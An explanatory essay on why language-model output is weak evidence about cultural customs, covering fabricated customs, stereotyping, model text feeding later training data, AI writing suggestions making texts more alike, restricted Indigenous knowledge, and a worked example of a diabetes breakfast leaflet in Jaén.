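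Invented sources are easier to catch than invented customs. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Anyone who looked for the decisions could discover that they didn't exist. Searching is less reliable for customs, because many real ones have never been written down. If a search finds nothing about a Javanese wedding rite that a model describes, the model may have made it up, or it may have learned it from one old forum post.

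People also invent things, but when historians discover that a chronicler lied, they can recheck everything else that relied on him. A curator who finds a mistake in a model's answer can't tell which of its other answers depend on the same bad page. This is one reason to heed Tonga and colleagues' warning against treating the customs they extracted as a formal dataset.

Farrell and Shalizi note that researchers with enough access to a model and its training text can trace an output back to individual texts. Few users have that access, and tracing would show only which texts influenced the answer, not whether their writers knew the subject. An assistant that searches a collection and links to the documents is a better solution, provided that readers follow the links. Models store information without recording its source, but nobody seems to have counted the errors that spread as a result.

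### Stereotypes that are partly true

Some errors are hard for local people to reject because they contain nothing exactly false. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) compared descriptions of Diwali that Indian participants wrote with and without suggestions from GPT-4o. One participant without suggestions mentioned earthen lamps, worshipping cows, and worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family. One with suggestions wrote about lights, sweets, new clothes, family gatherings and "happiness and warmth". Apart from its mentions of lamps and fireworks, the second description could almost be about Christmas, but a Hindu reader would probably agree with every word of it.

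Models may misrepresent a group partly because they learn about it from what outsiders write. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared four models with 3,200 participants across 16 demographic identities, and found that the models misrepresented groups and made their members look too alike. Model-written plots are also too alike. Rathore describes a study by Rettberg and Wigers in which GPT-4o mini wrote 11,800 stories for 236 nationalities. In nearly all of them, someone settles a small local conflict by reconnecting with tradition.

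Researchers have measured stereotyping quite well, at least in older models. A defender of using model output as evidence could reply that guidebooks have always stereotyped, and that a stereotype can be a reasonable first guess. That's true, but readers know that a guidebook is for tourists. The best protection is to ask local people what they would have written, rather than whether a model's description is correct.

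### Model text in later evidence

If people publish what models write, later models can learn from it. In an invented example, 60% of web pages about Andalusian breakfasts mention churros, and a model trained on them says "churros" every time. If a quarter of the pages in the next training set come from that model, the share rises to

$$0.75 \times 60\% + 0.25 \times 100\% = 70\%,$$

although nobody's breakfast has changed.

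Languages with little text online are the most exposed to machine-written text, because a few such pages can be a large share of the total. Many articles on the Greenlandic Wikipedia, for example, came from people who didn't speak Greenlandic and used machine translation, and in 2025 Wikimedia's language committee agreed to close the site. This is evidence of bad pages, but it doesn't show that they made a later model worse at describing life in Greenland. Testing that would require training the model with and without them.

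Developers can filter out suspect pages or give more weight to older text, though that text describes older customs. Surveys may be harder to protect. Wang cites a 2025 finding that AI agents can pass as human respondents and get past standard quality checks. Researchers who check a model against an online survey could therefore be comparing it with another model.

### Writing that drifts towards a default

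Even text that people write themselves may become weaker evidence of how they express themselves if AI suggests wording as they type. Agarwal and colleagues had 60 people in India and 58 in the United States write in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and write an email asking their boss for leave. Just over half of them saw GPT-4o's suggestions as they typed. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

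With suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 means the same. A program's accuracy at telling Indian from American writers fell from 90.6% to 83.5%, and from 82.9% to 60% for the emails alone. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time, since 36 of the 65 people with suggestions were Indian. The suggestions therefore removed most of the difference the program had been able to detect in the emails.

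The similarity result is less certain than its tiny p-value suggests, because the test treated about 7,000 pairs of texts as independent even though they came from 118 people and each text appeared in dozens of pairs. There is also little evidence that the suggestions changed what people chose to write about. Sushi appeared in three of 36 Indian texts written with suggestions and none of 24 written without them, while Christmas appeared in 13.9% with suggestions and 12.5% without.

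AI drafts can shift people's writing away from Western style as well as towards it. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 86 Japanese and 89 American employees wrote difficult emails to a supervisor in their own languages. They wrote one alone, one with a blunt AI draft and one with an apologetic, indirect draft. Without AI, the Japanese emails contained more apologies, polite requests and similar markers than the American ones. The blunt draft lowered the Japanese participants' count by 3.7 markers per 100 words, and the indirect draft raised the Americans' by 4.9. Drafts closer to a group's own style changed its count by only 0.2 and 0.5.

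Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts have more influence when they clash with the writer's culture. But participants' final emails consisted mostly of words from the draft (87% or more on average), so an unfamiliar draft was bound to change their writing more. The researchers also chose the drafts for maximum contrast and left out people who hadn't generated both, including about a third of the Americans. Even so, an email from an office in Osaka may no longer show how its sender would ask for a favour without a draft.

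It is much harder to show that the web as a whole is becoming more uniform. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) re-examined Liu's earlier finding that conservative comments in one Reddit forum had become more alike after ChatGPT appeared, compared with liberal comments in another. The similarity measure depended heavily on comment length. When they swapped every comment for a random one of similar length, 81% of the apparent effect remained. Answers on two technical Stack Exchange sites also appeared to become more alike because they had grown longer. After correcting for length, Liu and Shu found no sign that they had.

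That criticism doesn't invalidate the experiments. The texts in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment were of similar length in all four groups, and Liu and Shu still found the effect when they reanalysed another randomised experiment, on short stories. Writing assistants make people's texts more alike under test conditions, but it is still unclear whether they have done so across the web.

### Knowledge that isn't meant for everyone

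Archives can restrict access to records of songs, places and ceremonies that many Indigenous communities reserve for certain people, such as initiated men. The CARE principles for Indigenous data governance, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Authority to control is the hardest to reconcile with a language model, because pretraining can separate a description of a ceremony from the notice restricting who may read it, and a community can't easily withdraw the description later.

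In 1976, a court in Australia's Northern Territory stopped the sale there of a book by the anthropologist Charles Mountford because it disclosed secrets that Pitjantjatjara men had told him in confidence decades earlier. A bookshop can remove such a book from sale, but there is no equivalent step for a model trained on a scan of it.

The usual reply to the concern that models reveal restricted knowledge is that most cultural knowledge online is public, and that many communities want others to know about their traditions. Developers could also exclude collections when communities object. These points are fair, but they don't help a user who can't tell which parts of an answer are restricted. So far, people have mostly argued that this harm occurs rather than documented it. It is also awkward to measure, since a study that published the secrets a model revealed would reveal them again.

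### A defensible use: a leaflet about breakfast

Suppose an employee at a health centre in Jaén needs to produce a leaflet on breakfast for people with type 2 diabetes. The employee asks a model what local people eat and gets a well-written draft that advises against churros and hot chocolate. In the invented survey of Andalusian breakfasts, 2% of adults have churros on a working day.

The employee should first record the model and version, the date, the language, the exact prompt and whether the model could search the web. They should ask several times in both Spanish and English and save every answer. A colleague can then repeat the exercise next year. The record lets someone check whether the answers depended on the prompt's wording, though it doesn't make them true.

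Next, the centre should talk to patients before showing them the draft, which might make them think of churros. "What did you have yesterday, and where?" is a better question than "What do you usually have?" Five patients aren't enough. If 20% of people have only coffee, a random sample of five patients has a 33% chance ($0.8^5$) of including none of them. With 15 patients, the chance is under 4%.

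Patients should also read the finished text, because accurate information can still come across as rude. Kang, Lin and colleagues (*AdaCultureSafe*, 2026) tested models on customs from 22 countries and found almost no correlation between knowing about a custom and replying respectfully to offensive questions about it. The models knew most of the customs, which left little room for a correlation to appear, and other models helped to score the replies. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an accurate leaflet will have the right tone.

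To find out how common a habit is, the centre needs a diet survey rather than the model's percentages. If no recent survey covers the area, the receptionist could ask 200 patients what they had that morning. If 45% of them shared a habit, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, though clinic patients aren't typical of everyone in Jaén. The centre should also use recent figures, because models' descriptions of the present can be several years out of date.

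The last step is to check what the draft leaves out. The interviews might show that people eat a second, larger breakfast in a bar, while the draft gives advice about only one. The draft also omits the fifth of adults who have only coffee. This omission is more dangerous than the mistake about churros, because some diabetes medicines can lower blood sugar too far in people who skip meals.

The leaflet would cite the survey and the interviews for what people eat, and say that a model helped with the draft. If the centre has no time for any of this, it can still use the model to explain a doctor's information about diabetes in plain Spanish, but it should delete the sentences about what people in Jaén have for breakfast.
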